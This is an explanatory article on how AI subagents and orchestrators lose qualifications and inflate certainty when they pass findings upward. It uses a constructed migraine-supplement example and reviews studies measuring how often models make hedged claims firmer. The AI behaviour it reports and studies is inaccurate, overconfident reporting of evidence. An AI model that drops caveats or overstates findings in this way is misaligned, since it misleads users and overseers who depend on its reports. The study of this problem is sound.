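# How qualifications are lost and confidence inflated when AI agents summarize findings upward

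## How do subagents report to an orchestrator, and what counts as a qualification?

A multi-agent system is software in which several instances of a large language model (LLM) work on parts of one task. An LLM takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program gives it tools, such as a web search or a command line, returns the results as new text, and repeats the cycle until the model stops. Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

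A model works only from what it learned in training and the text currently available to it, called its context. The context holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any tool results. It has a maximum length, the context window, which engineers measure in tokens, the word fragments that models process. A thousand tokens make roughly 750 English words.

In many multi-agent systems, an orchestrator divides a task among subagents and combines their results. Each subagent does its part in its own context and sends back a short report, which is usually all the orchestrator sees of the work. A handoff is any point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input.

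A qualification is anything that limits a claim, such as the fact that a figure rests on a single press release or that the subagent gave up on a document that would not load. A subagent may notice such a limit, but the orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent writes it into the report, and the user learns of it only if the orchestrator writes it into the answer. Without its qualifications, a shaky intermediate result can look reliable to the next agent, a problem called confidence laundering.

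### One request, from question to answer

Claude's Research feature is a well-documented case. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes how it handles a query about AI agent companies. The lead agent (the orchestrator) first makes a plan and saves it to external memory, because the software truncates any context over 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. It then starts subagents and gives each a part of the question. The lead agent starts three to five subagents in parallel, and each needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, according to extracts from the account in Willison's blog post *Anthropic* (2025).

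Each subagent searches, evaluates the results and searches again, then returns its findings, in this case a list of companies. The lead agent combines the lists and either starts more subagents or ends the search. A separate citation agent then goes through the lead agent's draft and the source documents to find the passages to cite, and the user receives the result. The citation agent could link "the company has 400 customers" to a page on which the company merely claims to have 400 customers. Anthropic does not describe this agent comparing how firmly the draft and the source state a claim.

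Two models therefore write up each finding before the user reads it, and sometimes more do. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, subagents can start their own subagents, by default down to three layers below the main conversation, according to Anthropic's current documentation. A finding from the bottom layer can then pass through three reports and a final answer.

The software that passes reports between the models mostly doesn't change their wording. Claude Code scans each final report for text that imitates system messages and may insert a backslash or add a warning line at the top, but the scan doesn't remove or reword anything. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a manual for developers who build on the same software, warns that the orchestrator may summarize a report in its own response, and advises developers who want the original words to ask for them in the prompt. If a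 subagent finishes normally but its doubt doesn't reach the user, the cause is probably in what the models wrote.

Subagents also receive limited information from the orchestrator. A subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation. It gets its own instructions, often some project files, and a task message written by the orchestrator. (The exception is a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.) If the user explained at the start that an investment depends on the answer, but the orchestrator doesn't pass that on, the subagent has little basis for deciding which of its doubts are important enough to include.

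### Why the reports are short

Anthropic estimates that a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The cut can be deeper for simple lookups. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent that needs to know about an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. A subagent reduces the order history from more than 2,000 tokens to the 50 to 100 that the main agent needs.

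One reason subagents send summaries is that the orchestrator's context window has limited room. Five subagents that each used 50,000 tokens would together produce 250,000, more than the context window of the 2025 research system could hold. Five reports of 2,000 tokens each would take up a twentieth of it.

A larger context window would not remove the pressure, because models gradually recall information less accurately as the number of tokens grows, well before the window is full. Engineers call this context rot. Anthropic's guide gives two causes. The transformer, the architecture behind these models, relates every token to every other, so doubling the context quadruples the number of relationships among which the model must spread its attention. Models have also seen fewer long texts than short ones in training. OpenAI's *Subagents* page for its programming agent Codex also gives context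 rot as a reason to return summaries instead of raw output.

Multi-agent systems are also expensive. In Anthropic's 2025 data, agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many. The company still thought the expense worthwhile for some work. On its internal test of research tasks, a lead agent with subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent running the lead agent's model, with the clearest gains on questions that split into many independent searches. Much of that advantage seems to come from reading more. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

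By design, subagents read a great deal and pass little of it to the lead agent. Anthropic writes that "the essence of search is compression", and a subagent that returned everything it read would not be compressing anything.

In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Rahul Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a Claude Code session in which four subagents were working on one codebase. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. The tool it used unexpectedly fetched a subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and tool output, when a line or two on its progress would have been enough. A second check did the same. The transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context, so every later turn included them.

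Garg describes only one session. When he asked the orchestrator to criticize its own choices, it ranked the status checks as more wasteful than having four subagents duplicate each other's groundwork. He had no token counts for individual calls, so he reports that ranking as the orchestrator's account, not as a measured fact. He also gives no figures on whether the orchestrator's later decisions got worse. The incident does show that the full record takes up a lot of context and is hard to remove once it is there.

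A short report doesn't have to be overconfident. "May" is a single word, and a note that two documents would not load takes one line, so 1,500 tokens leave room for many such notes. A subagent has to leave something out to keep a report short, but it could cut something other than the qualifications.

A subagent may lose qualifications before it begins its report. When an agent's context fills up, the software can have the model summarize the work so far and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. Claude Code does this for subagents as well as for the main conversation. A subagent that has run for a long time may therefore be reporting from a summary of its own work, and that summary may omit a caveat it met early on. Anthropic's guide warns that aggressive compaction can lose details "whose importance only becomes apparent later", and many caveats are details of this kind. The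 full transcript stays on disk for 30 days by default, but the orchestrator does not ordinarily read it.

### Five kinds of qualification

Suppose one subagent in the search for AI agent companies researches a single start-up. Its report might contain any of the following sentences. The right-hand column shows each one without its qualification.

| Kind | In the subagent's report | After the loss |
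| :- | :- | :- |
| Hedge | The company may have stopped selling its first product. | The company has stopped selling its first product. |
| Scope limit | Sales to US customers doubled in early 2025. | Sales doubled. |
| Stated probability or strength of evidence | There is about a 70% chance that the company is profitable. | The company is profitable. |
| Source or verification status | The company's own press release gives 400 customers, with no second source. | The company has 400 customers. |
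| Admitted gap in the work | Two of the five regulatory filings would not open. | (nothing) |

A single sentence often combines several kinds of qualification. "In one small trial the drug appeared to help" contains a hedge, a scope limit and a remark on the strength of the evidence. The kinds are still worth distinguishing because losing them affects a text in different ways. If a summary drops the scope limits from a claim and leaves only "Sales doubled", the claim becomes broader but sounds no more confident, so a test that measures only how confident a text sounds could miss the change.

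An admitted gap is the easiest qualification to lose unnoticed because it isn't part of any one claim. Dropping it leaves every other sentence in the report unchanged, and the list of the start-up's investors looks complete. Report formats differ in whether they include a place for gaps. In *AOrchestra*, a system that creates subagents automatically, the orchestrator can only delegate or finish, so it depends on reports to learn what happens in its environment. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes these reports as typically containing a concise summary of the result, relevant files or references, and error messages if the run fails. They have no separate field for noting that a successful run relied on thin evidence, although the summary could mention it. *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, proposes a form with separate fields for status, claim, evidence, commands run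 and open questions. The slides also advise passing the original file from agent to agent instead of a paraphrase.

Occasionally the software adds the qualification itself. If a Claude Code subagent reaches its turn limit, the program marks the output as partial, whatever the subagent wrote. This safeguard cannot catch a subagent that stops on its own after reading three of five filings.

### Truth, expressed certainty and calibration

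*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models reword scientific and medical text, distinguishes between truth, expressed certainty and calibration. A claim's truth doesn't depend on its wording. Expressed certainty is how sure the text sounds. Calibration describes a whole set of claims, and it is good when, for example, the claims stated with 70% confidence turn out right about 70% of the time. The paper uses *certainty distortion* for a change in expressed certainty during a rewrite that was meant to preserve meaning. Upward distortion is certainty inflation.

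An orchestrator can raise expressed certainty and worsen calibration without changing accuracy. For example, a subagent returns ten claims, each marked as about 70% likely, and seven of them are true. As far as ten claims can show, it is well calibrated. The orchestrator copies all ten into its answer but leaves out the percentages. Accuracy is unchanged because the same seven claims are true, but expressed certainty has gone up. Calibration is much worse, because a reader will take all ten claims as nearly certain when three are false.

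If all ten had been true, 70% would have been too low, and the flat version would have been better calibrated. Dropping a qualification therefore misleads the reader only if the doubt was justified.

Belem and colleagues give a real example of this change from a collection of chest X-ray reports. A radiologist noted extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition, as one of several possible explanations. Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, paraphrased the passage and attributed the space to COPD outright. The finding, its location and the disease all match the original, and the new sentence may be true if the patient has COPD. But a clinician who reads only the paraphrase no longer has a reason to consider the other explanations, and might begin treating the wrong illness.

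Whether "caused by COPD" is a faithful paraphrase of "possibly explained by COPD" depends on the test. A checker that looks for names, numbers or findings absent from the source would pass it. A stricter checker that tests whether the source entails the new sentence should fail it, since a possible explanation does not entail a cause. Belem and colleagues describe a similar pair, "may cause" and "causes", as having the same meaning and differing only in certainty, which a logician would dispute. Under either test, the change is hard to detect in an orchestrator's answer, because the claim may happen to be true and the cited page does discuss COPD. To find it, a reader has to compare how certain the two sentences sound.

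## How does a tentative finding turn into a firm one on its way up?

The chest X-ray finding lost its hedge in a single rewrite. In an agent system, a finding usually goes through several rewrites, and each change can be so small that someone comparing consecutive versions sees little to object to.

### A constructed example

The trial and all four texts below are fictional. A user asks what helps with frequent migraines, and the orchestrator asks one subagent to look into dietary supplements. The subagent finds a small trial but can read only the abstract because the full paper is paywalled. It takes notes, searches further and eventually writes a report, which the orchestrator uses to answer the user.

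| Text | Wording |
| :- | :- |
| Source (the abstract) | In a six-week placebo-controlled trial of 24 adults with migraine, the supplement may have reduced migraine days (difference −1.1 a month, 95% confidence interval −2.6 to 0.4). |
| Subagent's notes | Supplement reduced migraine days by 1.1 a month vs placebo (−2.6 to 0.4). 24 adults, 6 weeks. Read abstract only, full text paywalled. |
| Subagent's report | A placebo-controlled trial demonstrates that the supplement reduces migraine days by about one a month. (Four paragraphs on other supplements follow.) Some of these trials were small and their results imprecise. |
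| Orchestrator's final sentence | People with frequent migraines should consider the supplement, which reduces migraine days by about one a month. |

The interval in the abstract runs from 2.6 fewer migraine days a month to 0.4 more. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with the supplement having no effect, and "may have reduced" is a fair summary.

The subagent drops the hedge in its notes, changing "may have reduced" to "reduced". A careful person might write the same notes, and the change does little harm so far because they still include the interval, the 24 adults, the six weeks and the remark about the abstract.

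A tentative finding becomes firm mostly when the subagent writes its report and strengthens the verb, for example from "reduced" to "demonstrates that". Belem and colleagues saw this when they asked models to rewrite scientific findings as newspaper copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini 3.1 model switched to verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' "we find".

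The subagent also drops the sample, the duration and the interval. This leaves a generic, a claim about the supplement that doesn't specify which people it applies to or how many were studied. Real cases are similar. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) quotes an abstract reporting that two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an effective and safe option for such patients, omitting the doses and the 26-week period.

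Changing "reduced" to "reduces" also broadens the claim, from what happened to 24 people to what happens to anyone who takes the supplement. In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, an abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. A change of tense is probably easy to miss because it looks like a matter of style.

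The report still contains a caveat, but the subagent has moved it away from the claim it qualifies. The sample size and the interval were next to the result in the notes, but a reader of the report learns four paragraphs after the result that "some of these trials" were small, and can't tell which ones.

Finally, the subagent never mentions in its report that it read only the abstract. A reader could find every other change by comparing the report with the abstract, but not this one, because only the notes and the transcript record how much the subagent read.

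The orchestrator makes the last change by turning a description into advice. Peters and Chin-Yee count this as a broadening too, since researchers may have held back from a recommendation because their evidence was too weak to support one. In one example from their data, an abstract stated that the findings had implications for government communicators, and Claude 2 wrote that such communicators "should consider" more formal designs. The migraine answer also omits the trial and the distant caveat, so the user can't see that the advice rests on a single study.

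Peters and Chin-Yee note that generics, the present tense and recommendations are legitimate when the evidence supports them, and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means for them now. Their study used the source text as its baseline and did not judge whether the source's conclusions were warranted. By that baseline, the final migraine sentence is clearly an overgeneralization.

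At no point did either model invent a study or a number. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, calls this kind of rewrite factwashing: the claim survives, but the reader can no longer tell who made it, how sure they were or when it held. Kwon's opening example is a memory system, software that stores facts from an agent's conversations for later use. The agent hears that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", the system stores as plain fact that Alice became an administrator on a certain date, and a later step gives her access that she should not have. (Kwon holds that nothing in this was hallucinated, though "promoted" has also become "administrator", which is a change of content.)

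Kwon writes that such rewrites can leave a stored claim falsely confident, because its hedge is gone, or uncorrectable, because its basis is gone and nobody can check it. The migraine answer has both problems. Restoring the "may" would fix the false confidence, but a reader still couldn't look up the trial or inspect the interval.

The orchestrator could have reported the finding faithfully by writing, "A trial of 24 adults hinted at about one fewer migraine day a month, but it could not rule out no effect, and the search covered only its abstract." That sentence has 29 words, 12 more than the orchestrator's, and an orchestrator with thirty findings might hesitate to add that many to each. Tight word limits seem to remove some kinds of content more than others. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-32B had a budget of 25 words per handoff, operational facts survived at a rate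 of 0.98, but boundary markers, a kind of metadata attached to those facts, survived at a rate of only 0.56.

### Confidence laundering and the interface argument

In the migraine example, the doubt was written down and the models left it out. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a lot of doubt is never written down.

Components of an agent system pass each other finished products, such as a search query, a tool call, a filled-in form field or an answer. The receiver needs them in that form, since a search engine, for example, can only run a specific query. But the sender may have considered several candidates before choosing one, and the finished product doesn't show how close the choice was.

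Shi and colleagues model the sender's state just before it commits as a probability distribution π over possible outputs, and the interface as a function Φ that picks one of them, for instance the most probable. Suppose the sender is choosing among three search queries. In a confident case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in a near-tie it gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If Φ picks the most probable query, it returns the first one both times. The entropy of the distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty, is about 0.33 bits in the confident case and about 1.58 bits in the near-tie, almost the maximum for three options. After the handoff it is zero in both, because only one query is passed on.

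The receiver therefore can't use the query to tell the two situations apart. If Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂), then any estimate g that the receiver computes from the output alone is the same in both: g(Φ(π₁)) = g(Φ(π₂)). Shi and colleagues call the loss of this difference "interface collapse". The result supports a distinction between doubt that the sender passes on and doubt that the receiver has to estimate from scratch.

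Suppose the orchestrator receives only the sentence "The supplement reduces migraine days by about one a month." It may have learned in training that supplement trials are often small, and so trust the claim less. Because the sentence doesn't describe the evidence behind it, the orchestrator would be just as cautious if the subagent had based it on a full reading of three trials with 2,000 participants.

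A real orchestrator can look beyond the subagent's output, though. If the report gives a link, the orchestrator can open the abstract and see the interval, which recovers the uncertainty reported in the trial. The subagent's own hesitation, perhaps over whether to call the trial promising or a null result, is harder to recover because no document contains it. The orchestrator could run the subagent several more times and see whether the answers agree. Shi and colleagues measure uncertainty in much this way in their experiment, by drawing 20 answers to each question. But this takes extra compute, and an orchestrator has little reason to do it when nothing in the report looks doubtful.

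Confidence laundering occurs when the receiver takes a fragile decision to be reliable because it arrives in a form that looks ready for use. A complete tool call looks executable, a filled-in field looks checked, and a verdict from a verifying agent looks authoritative. Shi and colleagues stress that this is not simply overconfidence in the psychological sense, since the subagent may have been quite unsure without its uncertainty reaching the orchestrator.

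In one of the paper's invented examples, the question is where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The next component receives a summary in which Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Both composers worked on it, so the question has no single answer, but a component that receives only the summary has no indication of this.

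A model can readily defer to a message without caveats. In a run logged in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a small model had to find the current temperature. Working alone, it chose the weather tool, which the benchmark labels as the correct next step. Then a larger model told it to read the messages next, with the plausible rationale that the tool had already run. The small model followed the instruction and got the step wrong. Nothing in the log indicates that the larger model was unsure, so this is a case of over-trust but not necessarily of laundering.

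One obvious reply to Shi and colleagues' argument is that the receiver could estimate the risk itself. They accept that this is useful and often necessary, but it happens after the handoff and can't fully recover the sender's state. Another is that the sender could attach a confidence score or a written explanation, which they think works when the risk is simple or easy to put into words. From a score of 0.6, however, the receiver can't tell whether the weak point was the query, the source or the reading of the source, and each needs a different remedy. They prefer to attach part of the sender's internal state, which they call latent uncertainty, and they report an experiment that supports this approach. They don't claim it is best everywhere, since it may require access to the models' internals and compatible components, and it is harder for people to interpret than a score or a sentence.

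By their own criterion, the migraine case doesn't need anything so elaborate, because "24 adults, interval includes zero, abstract only" is easy to put into words and a report in English, unlike a search box, has room for it. The interface argument explains well why doubt isn't passed on automatically and why a system has to provide a place for it. It explains less well why a subagent with the caveat in its notes and space in its report still left it out.

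### Three places to lose information

Xie and colleagues offer a way to find where in a handoff the loss occurs. In their setting, a main agent with a broad view hands off to an executor that has to take the next step. The method works equally well when a subagent reports upward.

It starts from a target, Z, which is whatever the receiver needs from the sender's side to choose its best next action. In the migraine case, Z could be whether to state the finding firmly, hedge it, or have someone obtain the full paper. Information about Z passes from the sender's context C to the message M, then to the receiver's internal representation of the target, R, and finally to the action A. The amount left at each point is measured by mutual information, written I(Z; C) and so on, which is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. All the quantities are conditional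 on what the receiver already knew. Each stage's loss is the drop from one point to the next.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Loss | Changes in the migraine example |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Externalization | The sender doesn't write it | I(Z; C) − I(Z; M) | Hedge deleted, verb strengthened, sample dropped, past tense made present, reading gap omitted |
| Absorption | The receiver doesn't take it up | I(Z; M) − I(Z; R) | Caveat moved away from its claim |
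| Action closure | The receiver takes it up but doesn't act on it | I(Z; R) − I(Z; A) | Description turned into advice |

The three losses add up to the total loss, I(Z; C) − I(Z; A), because the middle terms cancel. None of the losses can be negative, because no processing step can add information about Z that its input lacked (the data-processing inequality).

Suppose half of all findings are firm and half tentative, and the subagent's context always reveals which, so the context carries one bit about a finding's status. The subagent adds a caveat to half of the tentative findings and to none of the firm ones. Its report then carries only about 0.31 bits, so externalization loses 0.69. The loss is more than half a bit because reports without a caveat are now ambiguous, with one in three describing a tentative finding. If the orchestrator then states everything firmly, the remaining 0.31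 bits are lost too. How that loss divides between absorption and action closure depends on whether the orchestrator registered the caveats it received.

The theorem assumes that the receiver is "bottleneck-factorized", meaning that it first turns the message and its own view into the internal representation R, then chooses its action from R and its own view without going back to the message. This may not describe an LLM well, because an orchestrator keeps the report in its context and can draw on it again for every word it writes. Defining R as everything that happens inside the model would satisfy the condition but make R very hard to measure. The three stages are probably more useful as a guide to where to look than as quantities to measure in a real orchestrator.

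Some of the placements in the table need explaining. The subagent deleted the hedge in its notes, before any handoff, but the abstract was still in its context, so the information was lost only when the report went out without it. If compaction had already removed the abstract, and the notes had not preserved the interval, the loss would have happened earlier and would not appear in this total. The moved caveat is a mixed case. The orchestrator could have taken up the fact that some trials were small, but didn't. The subagent had also left out which trials they were, and that part is externalization.

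Some evidence suggests that a receiver can miss information that is present but awkwardly placed or phrased. Xie and colleagues recoded messages into a less direct form that kept the target the same. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark, by 6 and 3.5 points on two others, and not at all on a fourth. In Kwon's *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compressed sets of eight notes to 25 words. When a note's caveat stood in brackets after the claim, the model stored the claim as bare fact 28% of the time, compared with 11% when the same caveat had its own labelled field. Kwon varied the caveat's form but not its distance from the claim, so this is only indirect evidence about a caveat four paragraphs away.

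Action closure is the least intuitive of the stages, and Xie and colleagues isolated it by giving identical messages to eight models. The messages were instructions about code, and each model had to name the right file and the right action. Six of the eight chose the right action at least 92% of the time once they had the right file. GLM-5 found the file in 74% of cases but chose the right action in only 55% of those, and for MiniMax-M2.5 the figures were 61% and 5%. In one logged case, GLM-5 was told to edit a certain file. It named that file but chose to read it first, explaining that it needed to examine the current code before making the fix. The scoring counts this as an error, although many programmers would do the same, so some of the measured loss may be ordinary caution. If the message were a caveat instead of an instruction, the equivalent error would be an orchestrator noting in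 its reasoning that the migraine trial was tiny but recommending the supplement anyway.

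## How often do language models raise the certainty of a text they rewrite?

The migraine finding became firmer in several small steps, but we can't tell from a constructed example how common such steps are. The most direct measurements come from Belem and colleagues, who had models reword single sentences, whole abstracts and radiology reports, then compared how certain the original and the reworded version sounded. Their experiments include no orchestrators or subagents, but they isolate a step that occurs at most handoffs, when a model rewords someone else's claim.

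### Measuring a change in certainty

Let x₀ be the original text, x₁ the model's rewrite, and c(x) the certainty a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The certainty difference is δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀), which is positive when the rewrite sounds more certain than the original. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero, however small the difference. It includes both inflation (δ > 0) and deflation (δ < 0). If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain and 20 sound less certain, the distortion rate is 50% and the ratio of inflation to deflation is 1.5.

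We can't read c(x) directly from a sentence, so Belem and colleagues first tried older classifiers that score each text separately. These detected added hedges but mostly missed increases in certainty. One scored a sentence with "suggested" at 0.997 out of 1, which left almost no room for a higher score when "strongly support" replaced "suggested".

GPT-5.4 mini compares the original and the rewrite side by side, labelled Text A and Text B, without being told which is which. It reasons about what makes each one sound certain, then chooses one of five answers for which sounds more certain: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B. Because models can favour a text for its position, it compares each pair twice, with the order swapped. If the two answers agree on direction but not on strength, the weaker one counts. If they disagree on direction, the pair counts as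 a tie. In the science tasks, the two orders gave conflicting answers for 7 to 18% of pairs.

An earlier version of this judge was tested on pairs with known answers. It recognized 99 of 100 deliberately weakened sentences and 91 of 100 deliberately strengthened ones. Of 100 rewordings meant to keep certainty the same, it rated 62 as ties, 9 as more certain and 4 as less certain, and gave inconsistent answers on the other 25. Some of those 13 differences may be real, since human checkers also agreed poorly on these pairs. Either way, a distortion rate of 12% could be mostly background noise, but a rate of 75% is too high for that.

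The study mainly checked the judge by comparing it with people. After removing nine participants for inattention and similar problems, it had 129 annotators, all US adults with a degree. Each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240, which gave about 11 opinions per pair. Agreement among annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge's judgments still correlated better with the average opinion than a typical annotator's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34.

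With agreement this low, the verdict on any single pair is unreliable, and the distortion rate depends heavily on how small a difference is counted. The direction of change is more reliable. Random disagreement should push verdicts up about as often as down, so over hundreds of pairs it would pull the ratio of inflation to deflation towards 1 rather than produce a ratio of 2. A systematic bias in the judge could produce that ratio, for instance if the judge rated fluent prose as more confident. The correlation with human opinion makes such a bias less likely but doesn't exclude it.

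### Single sentences

Five models rewrote 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The findings came from SPICED, a collection that pairs research findings with news reports about them. The X-ray sentences came from the same reports as the COPD example, half chosen because they sounded uncertain and half because they sounded certain. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote each finding as a sentence for *The New York Times* and simplified each X-ray sentence for a patient. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed, and the last two give the number of increases for each decrease.

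| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-ray |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

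The models changed the certainty of 37.5 to 75% of the scientific findings and 12.5 to 38% of the X-ray sentences. Most of these shifts were slight. Counting only the "clearly" verdicts lowers the rate for news rewriting from 44–75% to between 4.3 and 15.6%, although four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. Belem and colleagues also rescored the rewrites with one of the older classifiers, which gave rates of roughly 25 to 42% for the scientific rewrites and 3 to 13% for the medical ones. That classifier tends to miss increases, so its figures are probably too low, but they show how much the measured rate depends on the method used to score the rewrites.

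Some of the gap between science and radiology may also come from the prompts. The prompt for paraphrasing findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which encourages replacing words like "may" and "suggests". The prompt for simplifying X-ray sentences required preserving all clinical information and adding no interpretation. The paraphrasing figures therefore don't show how often models alter certainty without an instruction to avoid copying.

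In both fields, Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised the certainty of findings 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but decreases were still common. Claude Haiku stated roughly 37% of the findings with more certainty and 25% with less.

The two exceptions, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, differ on the X-ray sentences. Both were balanced on the scientific findings, but GPT-5.4 nano had the steepest upward lean of any model on X-ray sentences, while Llama weakened them more often than it strengthened them. Llama's exception may be due to the judge rather than the model, though. By the older classifier's count, Llama strengthened 21.7% of the scientific findings it paraphrased and weakened 11.6%, and it strengthened 11.8% of the X-ray sentences and weakened 1.2%. GPT-5.4 nano stayed close to balanced on the scientific findings under both measures.

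### Room to rise and room to fall

A model could raise certainty more often than it lowers it without favoring firm language. A heavily hedged sentence has a lot of room to become more certain and little to become less so, so if most of the sources were hedged, a model that changed certainty at random would mostly raise it.

To test this, Belem and colleagues had the judge compare the source sentences with one another, used the results to score each sentence's certainty, and selected the most hedged and most confident quarters. If only the room for certainty to rise or fall mattered, a model should raise the certainty of hedged sentences about as often as it lowers that of confident ones. Instead, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised 50 to 75% of the hedged findings, while the models lowered 20 to 50% of the confident ones. In radiology, models raised 25 to 30% of the hedged sentences and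 generally lowered fewer than 16% of the confident ones. Llama was again the exception, lowering confident sentences at least as often as it raised hedged ones.

This is good evidence against a purely mechanical explanation, but hedged sentences may have further to rise than confident ones have to fall, even though the two groups contain equal numbers of sentences. The few scores that appear in the paper suggest that they do. Among the scientific examples, a typical confident sentence scores about 25 times as high as a typical middling one, and the middling one scores about 90 times as high as a typical hedged one. The imbalance is even larger in radiology.

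Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite also raised the certainty of about 20% of the findings in the most confident quarter. This is harder to explain by room for an increase alone, since these findings had little left. Gemini, for example, changed "We show" to "Our findings demonstrate" in a sentence about the lasting effects of a single meal.

### Larger models

The five models in the main experiment are mostly small. Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger members of the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that were firmer or weaker than the original text. The "weaker" figures are the total distortion rate minus the "firmer" figures.

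| Model | News, firmer | News, weaker | X-ray paraphrase, firmer | X-ray paraphrase, weaker |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
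| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Model size has no consistent effect on how far models lean toward strengthening findings. When writing news, the larger Claude models strengthened under a third of findings, compared with about half for smaller Claude models, but weakened about as many. The larger Gemini model strengthened as many findings as the smaller one and weakened fewer, so it leaned further toward strengthening.

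Contrary to what the paper's title suggests, GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them when it wrote news, and GPT-5.4 mini also weakened them more often than it strengthened them. The judge was itself GPT-5.4 mini and could be biased towards its own family, but the older classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order and also rated GPT-5.4 mini's news sentences as weaker more often than firmer. On X-ray sentences, the same GPT models strengthened claims much more often than they weakened them. The direction of the error therefore depends on the combination of model and task, and orchestrators built on different models could need different corrections.

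### Whole documents

A subagent rarely rewrites one sentence at a time, so a further experiment tested the same five small models on longer texts. They worked on 500 research abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and on the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports that each contained at least one uncertain sentence. The models had two tasks for the abstracts. One was to state the main finding in a single sentence, as if for a literature review, which is close to what a research subagent does. The other was to reword the whole abstract at about the same length.

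Here the judge first matched claims in the output to claims in the source, then compared the certainty of each pair. Between 15 and 25% of the claims from abstracts changed in certainty, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as frequent as decreases. Even GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, which were the exceptions on single sentences, strengthened more than three claims for each one they weakened. In the X-ray reports, only 2 to 5% of sentences changed in certainty, and increases were 0.9 to 4.6 times as frequent as decreases.

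These rates are per claim. Claude Haiku strengthened 21% of matched claims, so a summary that carries over five claims would on average include about one that sounds more certain than its source. The rates exclude claims the model omitted, because those have no counterpart to compare.

The high ratios come from the version of the judge used for abstracts, which Belem and colleagues did not check against constructed pairs. They checked the X-ray version on 160 such pairs, but they also used those pairs to refine its prompt. They describe the document results as initial evidence, which seems right. The tendency to raise certainty in abstracts is large enough that a moderate error in the judge would not erase it, but the difference between a ratio of 3 and one of 11 may not mean much.

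In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) started from the expressions of doubt in clinical documents. A rule-based program searched 1,200 discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports for phrases such as "possible", "likely" or "cannot exclude", and linked each one to the condition it described. This gave 9,184 pairs, sorted into five levels from certainly absent to merely under investigation. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then summarized each document for the next clinician or rewrote it for the patient. Without special instructions, they kept the original level less than half the time and turned roughly two in five pairs into definite assertions.

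The rates of two in five and 2 to 5% are not directly comparable because the studies counted different things. Belem and colleagues counted every matched sentence, and most sentences in an X-ray report are plain descriptions with no hedge to lose. Du and colleagues counted only phrases that state how likely or settled a condition is, in documents chosen for their variety of such phrases, and they counted a phrase as preserved only if its exact level survived. Their count is more relevant to a reader who wants to know whether a particular "possible" will reach the next clinician. However, two reviewers with medical backgrounds found that their program had extracted only 82% of a sample of pairs correctly.

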